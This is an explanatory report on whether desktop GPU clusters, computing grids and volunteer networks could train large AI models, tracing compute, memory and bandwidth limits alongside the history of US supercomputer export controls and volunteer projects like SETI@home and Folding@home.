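# Desktop GPU clusters, grid computing and government oversight of AI training

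## What training a large neural network demands of its computers

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the calculation that sets those numbers. Companies train the largest networks in data centres full of specialised chips. People without a data centre have looked elsewhere for computing power. One source is a desktop GPU cluster, which is one or a few ordinary computers with graphics cards, owned by a person or a small group. Another is grid computing, in which institutions agree to share the computers at their sites. Volunteer computing is a looser arrangement in which members of the public lend idle machines over the internet.

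Governments that oversee AI by counting, tracking or restricting computing hardware need to know who can train what on desktop GPU clusters and computing grids. If large models need a data centre, a government has a fairly small number of big buildings to watch; otherwise its job is much harder. The answer depends on whether the machines have three things, the last of which causes most of the difficulty: enough arithmetic per second, enough memory to hold the model while it changes, and enough bandwidth (data per second) between machines that work on the same model.

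### Arithmetic

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. It learns from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a training guide from a company that hosts openly released models, breaks each training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the computer works out how the error in those predictions would change if each parameter moved slightly; the resulting list, one number per parameter, is the gradient. In the optimisation step, the computer shifts every parameter a little in a direction that should lower the error. Then it takes the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 such steps, by the estimate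 of the research institute Epoch AI (2025), in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*

Nearly all the work of training a large neural network is multiplication and addition on big tables of numbers. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does thousands of these operations at once. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, and later developed from them the data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that train today's models.

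The amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted it for the transformer, the design behind current language models. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

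C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, the total number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP); N is the number of parameters; and D is the number of training tokens. FLOP/s is the number of these operations the hardware performs each second.

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect and its contributors trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on 1 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this took about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the largest models of 2025 took roughly a thousand times more.

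*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes the rule as the common approximation. Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, because it was small in the models they studied. Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each token, so N counts only the parameters in use. Still, the estimate is good enough that laws use the same kind of count to impose duties on models above a certain amount of training compute.

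Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*, gives the RTX 5090, a top consumer desktop card, a peak of 104.8 trillion FLOP/s at 32-bit precision. At that rate, one card would take about 18 years to perform 6 × 10²² FLOP. The actual time could be shorter, because the card does lower-precision arithmetic faster, or longer, because no real run keeps a chip at its peak.

In theory, a hundred such cards would cut the time to a little over two months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, estimated how large a model one could have trained in three months on the GTX 580, a gaming card that researchers used for a celebrated image-recognition network in 2012. Their simulation gave a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which they compare to GPT-4's, on 16 million cards costing about $5 billion. Enough old consumer chips can therefore supply the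 arithmetic. But the simulation assumed links between machines dozens of times faster than a home internet connection, and the result would not hold without them.

### Memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting larger models into GPU memory, put the requirement at 16 bytes per parameter under the usual training method, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that figure. Two bytes hold the parameter, two hold its gradient, and four hold a master copy of the parameter at higher precision. The remaining eight hold two running averages that Adam, the standard optimisation algorithm, keeps for every parameter.

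Training a neural network takes much more memory than storing its weights. The weights of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fill 3 GB, yet the standard software of 2019 could not train it on a single GPU with 32 GB. The 16 bytes needed for each parameter take up 24 GB of that memory. Much of the rest goes to activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the computer has to keep for the backward pass. Activations take up more memory as the batch size and the length of the text increase.

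At 16 bytes per parameter, the 10-billion-parameter model needs 160 GB. An RTX 5090 desktop card has 32 GB, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* specifications, and an H100 has 80 GB. The model therefore fills five RTX 5090s or two H100s, with no room left for activations. Hugging Face describes ways around this limit. Software can discard activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them, which takes extra arithmetic. It can also divide the 160 GB among many GPUs, which must then send each other the missing pieces, and this can require extra bandwidth.

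### Independent jobs and tightly coupled ones

Some large computing jobs split into pieces that never need each other's results. In an animated film, for example, different computers can draw different frames at the same time. A slow connection only delays delivery of the frames, and if one machine drops out, another can redraw its frame. Scattered computers suit this kind of work very well. Some parts of AI development can be divided in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that generating artificial training text and having a model make many attempts at problems for later scoring are both easier to split up than pre-training.

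In ordinary training, every step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Machines can divide the work within a step, but none can begin the next until they have all synchronised, which means bringing their copies of the model back into agreement. Every machine must therefore wait for the slowest one, and a single failure can stop them all.

Failures are common even in the best facilities. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research on its system for training over the internet, cites Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B. That run used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy each time because it owned the machines and could replace the broken ones. On a network of home computers, where somebody leaves every few minutes, a conventional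 run would make little progress between restarts.

A large total of FLOP/s across many home computers is therefore, by itself, little evidence that they could train a large neural network. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn against applying that figure to AI training because the workloads are so different.

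### Two ways to divide a training run

In data parallelism, each machine holds a full copy of the model and calculates a gradient from a different part of the batch. Once per step, the machines average their gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. The machines usually pass the data around a ring, and each one sends nearly twice the size of the gradient. Data-centre software avoids much of the delay from this exchange by sending the gradient for some layers while the GPU is still calculating the gradient for others.

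Communication can be hidden behind computation only on fast links. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, each GPU exchanges data at 900 gigabytes per second inside a machine with eight H100s, and at 100 gigabytes per second between machines in the same cluster. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the speed between distant data centres can drop to hundreds of megabits per second. According to Epoch AI, a typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second, less than a hundredth of a gigabyte per second.

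At 32 bits per parameter, the 10-billion-parameter model's gradient is 40 GB, so each machine sends about 80 GB per step, which takes three hours at 60 megabits per second. Hugging Face puts the usual batch for recent models at 4 to 60 million tokens. With 4 million tokens per batch, training on a trillion tokens takes 250,000 steps, and the exchanges alone would last about 84 years. With 60 million, they would last between five and six years. Still larger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that beyond a certain size a bigger batch teaches the model little more per step, so the extra computation is wasted. Sending 16-bit numbers would halve all these times, but training would still be too slow. Since 2018 researchers have found ways to reduce communication much further, by synchronising rarely or compressing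 what the machines send, and most serious attempts at training over the internet depend on these methods.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model instead of the data. A neural network consists of layers that process the input one after another, and each machine holds a few of them. The first machine passes its results to the second, and so on; in the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. This reduces the memory each machine needs. Eight machines could share the 160 GB of the example at 20 GB each, which fits on a desktop card with some room left for activations. However, with one batch moving through the pipeline, only one machine is busy at a time. Engineers reduce this idle time, called the pipeline bubble, by splitting the batch into small pieces and feeding them in one after another. But each piece has to cross every boundary between machines, and Avraham and colleagues put that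 traffic at hundreds of megabits per piece without compression, which would take several seconds per crossing on the home connection.

Large data-centre runs combine data and pipeline parallelism with tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications among GPUs and requires them to exchange results after every one or two multiplications. Epoch AI gives the example of Falcon-180B, which trained on 4,096 GPUs as 64 copies of the model, each cut into 8 pipeline stages, with each stage spread over 8 GPUs. Tensor parallelism produces so much traffic that engineers normally keep it inside a single machine, so data and pipeline parallelism are the practical choices for scattered computers.

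### Training from scratch, fine-tuning and running a model

"Training" can mean pre-training, which builds a model from random or nearly random parameters, or fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model to a task or a body of data. The two differ greatly in scale. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) treats them separately even for GPUs scattered across institutions, because fine-tuning raises its own concerns, such as who may see the data.

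The 6 × N × D rule applies to both pre-training and fine-tuning, but D is usually far smaller in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the 10-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 16 hours on the desktop card that needed 18 years for pre-training. Memory is still an obstacle to changing every parameter, but some methods change only a small set of parameters and need much less memory. Fine-tuning also depends on someone else having paid for the pre-training and released the resulting model. A claim that people can train a large model at home may therefore be true only of fine-tuning.

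Running a finished model is easier still, because it needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token. Each parameter fills two bytes at 16-bit precision, so the example model occupies 20 GB and fits on one RTX 5090. But Kryś and colleagues point out that serving a large model to many users still takes specialised hardware that most people can't afford.

### Three arrangements

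Attempts to train models outside a single data centre fall into three groups, which differ in who owns the hardware and what connects it.

| Arrangement | Owner of the hardware | Location | Connection between machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop GPU cluster | One person or small group | One room | Internal wiring or a local network |
| Distributed training | Usually one company | Several distant sites | Dedicated fibre-optic lines |
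| Decentralised training | Many independent owners | Homes, laboratories, small data centres | The public internet |

Many authors use the last two names interchangeably. Dong and colleagues call both kinds "decentralized" and distinguish them as organizational and community-driven. Epoch AI uses the word for a single company's linked data centres and, in its later article on internet training, for pooled hardware too. In the headline of Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the word also covers runs that one company spreads over several sites. Engineers have long used "distributed training" for any run on more than one GPU, which today includes the training of every frontier model (a model among the most capable of its date).

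Kryś and colleagues propose a cleaner division. They call training distributed when a central organisation coordinates hardware at several distant sites, and give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as their example. They call it decentralised when a community supplies the hardware and no central body coordinates it. The second definition is a little too strict for existing systems. They list INTELLECT-1 as decentralised but concede that no training system had yet become fully so. Agora doesn't fully fit the definition either. Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the network, yet one gatekeeper program admits every machine to the run.

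Hardware ownership is the safer way to distinguish distributed from decentralised training. In this report, distributed training means training across distant sites under one coordinating organisation. Decentralised training means training on hardware that many independent owners contribute, however much central coordination remains. Dispersed training covers both.

The difference matters because a company can solve the bandwidth problem by paying for a faster network. Epoch AI described a hypothetical training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fibre carrying 6 petabits per second, about a hundred million times the home upload speed above. It estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Volunteers cannot buy such a network, so they must reduce the traffic instead.

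## Clusters of ordinary computers and the supercomputer export controls, 1993–2006

The United States tried to control computing power well before it was concerned about AI. In the 1990s companies needed a government licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, whose armed forces could use them to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. The rules depended on the speed of each machine, but engineers were learning to join slower machines, which anyone could buy without a licence, into clusters faster than the limit. The government raised the limit repeatedly, and in 2006 it adopted a new measure that exempted clusters built with ordinary networks.

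### Licences by speed

From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The figure was theoretical because manufacturers calculated it from a machine's design instead of timing the machine on a real job. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export licences for the department, explains the reasoning in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). A rating for export control has to be easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit, and must produce a single number for each computer.

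Export controls were manageable while supercomputers were rare. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) write that before the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers, nearly all from American firms. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the limit to 1,500. In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by how likely each was to misuse a computer or pass it on.

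| Tier | Examples | Rule in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Canada, Japan, Australia | No licence needed |
| 2 | South America, South Africa, several former Eastern bloc countries | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba | Sales essentially prohibited |

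Most of the later argument was about tier 3. In July 1999 the administration announced limits of 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones, and the civilian limit soon rose to 20,000. In August 2000 the administration replaced both limits with a single one of 28,000. It raised that to 85,000 in January 2001, and the Bush administration raised it to 190,000 a year later.

By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 limits, a seller would have needed a licence to supply any of these desktops to a Russian or Chinese military laboratory, and to supply the faster ones to any buyer in either country.

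The US government did have some success when it looked for whole machines. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence requirement and installed them at Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons research institute of the Chinese army, and the machine was back in the United States that November. In both cases American officials could identify the particular machines in dispute, which would have been much harder with a collection of ordinary PCs.

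### Which computers a government can keep track of

Soon after the Cold War, *High-Performance Computing*, by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, examined what a government can control. Its authors were American and Russian, and one was the head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16. At that time, strict safeguards required operators of a computer of 195 MTOPS or more to keep nationals of restricted countries away from it, leave it off all networks and inspect its usage logs every day.

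Such close supervision was possible because there were so few supercomputers. Cray, the best-known maker, had just over 300 of its main models in use, and each took considerable effort to install, so keeping track of them was fairly easy. Manufacturers sold about 500,000 workstations (powerful desktop computers used by engineers) a year, and tens or hundreds of their processors could fit in a suitcase. Goodman and colleagues recommended that governments greatly reduce controls on any technology with sales of 100,000 units or more, unless they had compelling reasons not to.

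They thought that custom-made components and specialised software were better targets. Intel, for example, built parallel computers mostly from standard parts, but the hardware was almost useless without the company's own system software. But clusters were already weakening this argument. IBM was advertising that a group of its RS/6000 workstations had replaced a Cray at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Anyone could get some of the software for such a cluster for free, including a program from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that let several machines work on one problem.

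The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned two larger studies from Stanford University, and Seymour Goodman and Peter Wolcott worked on both. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, tested the premises behind the controls, and Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set them out as three conditions:

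- There are problems of great importance to national security that a country can solve only with a fast computer, or can otherwise solve only very badly.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on these problems.
- Fast computers have features that allow a government to control them effectively.

These conditions limit where a licensing threshold can be set. It has to be above the speed of computers that are sold too widely for any government to control. It also has to be below the speed that the important military work requires, or computers capable of that work could be exported without a license. As ordinary computers get faster, the lower limit rises, and if it passes the upper limit, no threshold will work.

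The 1995 study concluded that governments could not effectively control exports of certain computers, and defined the limits of what they could control. By 1998 Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged that hardware controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They found plenty of military applications, but ones that strongly met all three conditions were getting harder to find.

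Some examples in McLoughlin and Fergusson's briefing show why. The designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, used a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, less than a tenth of the rating of a fast desktop in 2004. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. A fast computer can simulate a nuclear explosion, but the simulation relies on data from real tests, which few countries have. The countries that do have it, including Russia and China, gain the most from a fast computer because they can use it to improve their weapons with fewer tests or none.

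### Beowulf clusters

The best-known clusters of the period were called Beowulfs. A Beowulf was a set of ordinary computers, usually PCs, connected with off-the-shelf network equipment and used as one parallel computer. Much of the software was free, including the Linux operating system. In *How Fast is My Beowulf*, Bailey considers speed arguably the main reason to build one, since people turn to a cluster when a single machine isn't enough.

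To use a cluster, a programmer divides a calculation into parts that different machines can work on at the same time. In a weather simulation, each PC might handle one region and exchange border values with the PCs handling adjacent regions at every step. The machines have to wait for each other's results, as they do in neural network training, but a Beowulf's owner could keep the delays short by putting the machines in one room on a local network.

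The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined what such clusters meant for the export controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) includes photographs of two clusters built from parts of this kind. One was Grendel, a Beowulf at Clemson University in South Carolina, and the other was at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country.

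### The GAO's study of December 2000

GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because it applied to individual machines and could not stop a country from linking many uncontrolled ones. A technical committee advising the Commerce Department had reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components. Livermore confirmed the figure in February 2000. The President raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS that August, when clusters had already reached two and a half times that. Livermore's analysts warned that anyone who ignored clustering would have a "false sense of security".

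The figure of 70,000 MTOPS may overstate what a cluster could do. GAO itself noted that multiplying one machine's rating by the number of processors in a cluster ignores the time the machines spend distributing tasks and exchanging intermediate results. A cluster could therefore match a supercomputer's rating and still take longer to solve the same problem. Livermore estimated that clusters of off-the-shelf parts performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. But connecting the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost.

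Building a cluster took relatively little expertise, and officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that people in China, India and other places had that expertise. They stressed that running a cluster was harder than building one. A working computing centre has to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between the computers, their disks, the network and the archive. Supercomputer manufacturers supplied software that automated these tasks, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do them by hand.

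This was a real obstacle, but mainly one of labour. Livermore noted that American laboratories paid manufacturers for this support, while India and China had plenty of skilled workers at low wages and might find it much less of a problem. One Indian computing centre was already advertising a new system of clustered workstations, although the centre was on the American list of organisations that might divert goods to weapons programmes.

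Some calculations did not suit clusters. GAO's experts mentioned problems that could not be divided into parallel parts, and battlefield operations that needed an answer very quickly. A limit on single powerful machines could still be effective where such work required one and mattered to the military. However, the President's report of August 2000 acknowledged that a small number of applications still required traditional computers but did not identify those applications.

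GAO also found MTOPS a poor measure of a single machine's performance. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. At a 1997 meeting, officials and computer experts had found that a machine's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

The Commerce Department's committee had examined three replacements for MTOPS, none of which solved the problem of clustering:

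- A limit on the number of processors would have been simple, and officials would not have had to change it with each new chip. But the committee found no agreed definition of a processor, and the number gave no better indication of speed than MTOPS did.
- A measure of power consumption related a computer's watts per MTOPS to the size of its box. The committee rejected it because two equally fast computers could get different results if their cases or disk drives differed.
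- A standard test called Linpack would have measured speed directly. But the result depended on the customer's operating system, and some industry representatives expected designers to find ways around any test that the government chose.

GAO collected nine further ideas from experts, some of which dealt with clusters more directly. The government could restrict the switches and network cards that connect computers, but factories around the world made these and sold them cheaply. It could restrict software, but some of the software for clusters was free on the internet. It could attach monitoring devices to exported computers, but these would work only if the customer cooperated, and officials doubted that remote monitoring could reveal what a computer was calculating. It could also raise the threshold to 70,000 MTOPS, the speed that clusters had reached, which would have made the rules consistent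 but ended control of all computers below that speed.

GAO recommended that a panel of experts study these ideas, and that the Defense Department work out how to counter any military gains other countries made from computers they could buy freely. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they were already reviewing similar questions. GAO asked for evidence of these reviews and received none.

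### The dispute over higher thresholds

A 1997 law required the President to justify to Congress every increase in the threshold. He had to report how widely computers of that speed were available from other countries, what military uses they might have, and how those uses would affect national security.

The Clinton administration based its export threshold mostly on which computers were widely available. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and officials expected computers with eight newer processors to reach 26,000 early the next year. They expected companies to make tens of thousands of the new chips and systems each month, too many to control, so they set the threshold slightly higher, at 28,000. They also argued that hardware alone was not enough to build a weapon, that most of the countries concerned had little experience with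 military computing, and that the United States needed to keep its lead in making processors and computers.

The computer industry also argued that foreign competitors would take any sales it lost and spend the profits on research. This risk was easy to exaggerate. McLoughlin and Fergusson calculated that China bought only 3 percent of American exports of computers and components in 2004, though the companies may have cared more about the market's growth than about that year's sales.

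GAO thought the administration's justifications were inadequate. The administration had discussed clustering in its reports, but had not told Congress that clusters already exceeded the new limits. In August 2000 the administration listed 22 military uses of computers, although its source, a 1998 Stanford study, had identified 172 that had been run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The administration also did not explain what China or Russia could do with the faster machines. It could not have found this in the Stanford study, because the national security agencies had given few answers when the researchers asked which countries could make good use of fast computers.

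The same dispute returned when the Bush administration raised the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration told Congress in December 2001 that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server by May. The forecast had come from the industry. The administration began its review after a letter from a coalition of computer companies, whose co-chairman was Unisys's director of government affairs.

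Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. GAO saw this as a reason to study the consequences before allowing such machines to be exported without a licence. The State Department instead concluded that the controls protected very little, since nearly all military work could run on machines below the threshold. It added that Livermore and Los Alamos were moving to clusters of generally available workstations, and that clusters could do the same work as controlled machines in the vast majority of applications.

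The Defense Department was divided over clusters. An internal study in October 2001 found that they did not match the overall performance of manufactured supercomputers and did not justify ending controls on all classes of fast computer. Two of the department's offices nevertheless believed that other countries could now build clusters of more than 190,000 MTOPS. The Defense Intelligence Agency and another office thought those countries still faced serious obstacles.

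The Commerce Department defended the higher limit by quoting GAO's own 2000 finding that clusters had made the controls ineffective. GAO answered that clusters still lost some speed and were difficult to operate, and that a country allowed to buy a 190,000-MTOPS server would avoid both problems.

GAO's two positions are compatible if the purpose of the controls was to delay other countries. A government that cannot keep fast computing from a determined country may still be able to make it slower and harder to obtain. But delay is a more modest aim than the controls began with, and its value depends on how long it lasts. The State Department thought that weapons calculations might take "slightly longer" on uncontrolled machines. GAO wanted a proper assessment, which the administration had not done.

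### The measure that replaced MTOPS

By 2001 officials and industry representatives widely agreed that MTOPS was out of date, but the 1997 law used it. That January President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on fast computers but was keeping them because the law required it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's licensing and notification requirements. A panel of government and industry experts met in 2004 and agreed on a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance. The United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on sensitive exports, adopted it in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added it to American rules the following April.

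The formula starts with the rate R at which each processor can add and multiply high-precision (64-bit) numbers. It multiplies this rate by a weight W and adds up the results:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were typical of traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for all other processors. The weights reflect the share of its peak speed that each type achieved on relevant work. MTOPS had overrated machines with ordinary processors relative to vector machines. The unit of the new measure is the Weighted TeraFLOPS, or a trillion weighted FLOP/s, and the government set the threshold for tier 3 countries at 0.75.

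GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) repeats most of GAO's earlier criticisms. Officials could not document how they had chosen the new threshold of 0.75 and had not properly assessed the military uses of the computers they were releasing. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. Under the new threshold, companies could sell 28 of them to countries such as China and Russia without a licence or conditions.

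The controls barely affected clusters built with ordinary networks. In its guide to the formula, the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters not to add together the performance of machines connected by a standard network. The cluster's rating was that of its fastest machine. The bureau described this as "consistent with past practice" under MTOPS. The rule covered Ethernet, the usual office network, and the faster InfiniBand and Myrinet. If the manufacturer had built its own high-performance network, however, the exporter had to count every processor.

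Two examples in the guide use processors of the same speed, 5.2 billion FLOP/s each. An ordinary server with four of them has a rating of 0.00624 Weighted TeraFLOPS, and a cluster of these servers connected by Ethernet has the same rating however many servers it contains. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 processors, connected through Cray's own network, has a rating of about 1.6. A cluster of 256 ordinary servers would have the same number of processors and the same theoretical speed, but its rating would be less than a hundredth of the threshold.

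This made some sense because few companies made special high-performance networks, so officials could keep track of them, and Goodman and colleagues had recommended concentrating on custom-made components. But it did not answer GAO's 2000 objection that a country could build a powerful computer from parts that needed no licence. GAO nevertheless recorded its recommendation for an expert panel as implemented, based on the new formula. It recorded no action on its other recommendation, that the Defense Department prepare for what other countries might do with the computers they could buy freely.

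## Grids, volunteer networks and botnets, from 1996

The owner of a Beowulf cluster had to buy every machine in it. From the mid-1990s, the internet let researchers use computers that belonged to other people. Members of the public lent their computers to volunteer projects, and institutions shared theirs through computing grids. Criminals also used the internet to take over computers and run them as botnets. All of these networks collected a lot of computing power, but they suited work that splits into independent jobs, and training a large neural network does not split that way.

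### From prime numbers to proteins

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, which began in January 1996, was the first volunteer computing project. Its members look for prime numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1. Each candidate needs its own test, so a home computer can work on one for weeks without exchanging data with any other machine.

SETI@home, which started in 1999 at the University of California, Berkeley, searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. According to a paper by the project's team, *SETI@home* (2025), each home computer received 107 seconds of recording from a narrow band of frequencies. This was about a million samples of a few bits each, or less than a megabyte, but analysing it took a lot of computation. A signal from a transmitter on a rotating planet would drift in frequency at an unknown rate, so the software corrected the recording for as many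 as 123,000 possible rates and searched the corrected versions for several kinds of signal. It then returned at most 30 detections.

Even a slow telephone line could carry files of this size. By contrast, each machine in the earlier example of a 10-billion-parameter model would have to send about 80 GB at every training step.

*HEP@Home*, a paper on volunteer computing for particle physics, reports that SETI@home had about a million computers and supplied about 60 trillion FLOP/s, compared with about 12 trillion for a large supercomputer at the time. By February 2007, SETI@home had just under 600,000 participants with more than 1.3 million computers, according to *Astrophysics in 2006* (2007).

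Folding@home's work was harder to divide because it simulates how proteins fold and move, and each moment of a simulation depends on the one before. *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), an account by the project's founders, says that a processor could simulate about a nanosecond of a protein's motion per day. A few microseconds would have taken decades. The founders launched the project in October 2000, and in about a year more than 40,000 participants contributed 10,000 years of processor time.

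Each moment in a protein simulation depends on the one before, and the researchers got around this by running many short simulations from different starting shapes. Each simulation shows how the protein moves between a few shapes, and together they give a statistical map of all the shapes and how likely the protein is to change from one to another. Training a neural network is also a long chain of dependent steps, but this method doesn't work for it. A thousand short training runs from different starting points would produce a thousand poorly trained models, and averaging their parameters would not generally make a good one.

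Even Folding@home ran some of its simulations on a commercial cloud. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations of the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. The researchers first ran 22 rounds of simulations on Microsoft's cloud, using the results of each round to choose the starting shapes for the next. Volunteers then ran a much larger set of independent simulations, which covered over a millisecond of the protein's motion, compared with about 19 microseconds in the cloud.

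### The life of a job

Early projects each wrote their own software for handing out work. In 2002 a team at Berkeley began to develop BOINC, a free system that any project could use, and the first project based on it started in 2004. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, explains how a job passes through the system:

1. The project's scientists divide their problem into jobs and put the input files on a server. Ideally a job takes about an hour. A job that takes five minutes on a fast desktop could take a week on a phone, so the server can send bigger jobs to faster machines.
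2. A program on the volunteer's computer contacts the server, describes the hardware and requests work. The server picks a job that the computer will probably finish before the deadline.
3. The computer downloads the files and runs the job at the lowest priority, so that it interferes little with whatever the owner is doing. The program saves its progress every few minutes in case the owner switches the machine off.
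4. The computer uploads the result. If none arrives by the deadline, which may be several weeks away, the server creates another copy of the job for a different machine.
5. The server compares results from two unrelated computers. If they agree, it accepts them. Otherwise it sends out a third copy, and continues until enough results match or the job reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

The comparison in the last step catches both faulty hardware and cheating. Volunteers are unpaid, but they have a motive to cheat because projects award credit for finished work and publish rankings. Prime searches are especially easy to cheat because a participant could answer "not prime" every time and almost always be right. To prevent this, a project can require extra output that depends on the intermediate steps of the calculation.

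Results can also differ when no one has tampered with them. Different processors round numbers differently, and in many physical simulations a tiny difference grows until the results no longer match. BOINC can deal with this by sending all copies of a job to computers with the same kind of processor and operating system. Running every job twice wastes at least half of the network's capacity, so the server records which machines return correct results and checks the reliable ones less and less often.

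For suitable work, volunteer computing is cheap for scientists because the volunteers pay for the computers and the electricity. Anderson estimates that a large project cost its scientists about $100,000 a year and supplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would have cost $42 million on Amazon's cloud.

Getting enough people to join was harder. At the end of 2018, about 700,000 devices took part in some 30 volunteer projects and supplied an average of 9.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Anderson put the potential at hundreds of times 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than a thousand times as much. He started from the world's 2 billion home desktops and laptops and assumed that 5 to 10 percent of people would take part, the share that studies had found among people who learn about volunteer computing. But the 700,000 devices were only about one for every 3,000 of those computers. Estimates of what volunteers could do for AI have the same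 weakness if they start from the number of computers in the world.

### Folding@home's peak in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic led far more people to join Folding@home, which grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months. On 13 April 2020 the project announced that it had reached about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Windows Central reproduced the statement in *Folding@home coronavirus project is 15 times faster than any supercomputer* (2020). Epoch AI uses the FLOP/s figure to estimate how large a training run volunteers might support.

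Zimmerman and colleagues, scientists on the project, later published a much lower estimate of the peak: 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, from about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. Kryś and colleagues calculated that the GPUs supplied about 94 percent of the total. These device counts are sometimes cited alongside the figure of 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but they belong to the lower estimate.

| Estimate | Devices included | GPUs | Processor cores | FLOP/s |
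|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project statistics, 25 March 2020 | Active in the previous 50 days | 436,000 | 4.6 million | 1.55 × 10¹⁸ |
| Announcement, 13 April 2020 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Zimmerman and colleagues | Active in a three-day period | 280,000 | 4.8 million | 1.01 × 10¹⁸ |

The March statistics come from Shilov (2020), in *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*. They included any device that had returned a result in the previous 50 days, even if its owner had since switched it off or left the project. Zimmerman and colleagues say that the project's website used a longer period than theirs for historical reasons, so the April announcement probably counted inactive devices too.

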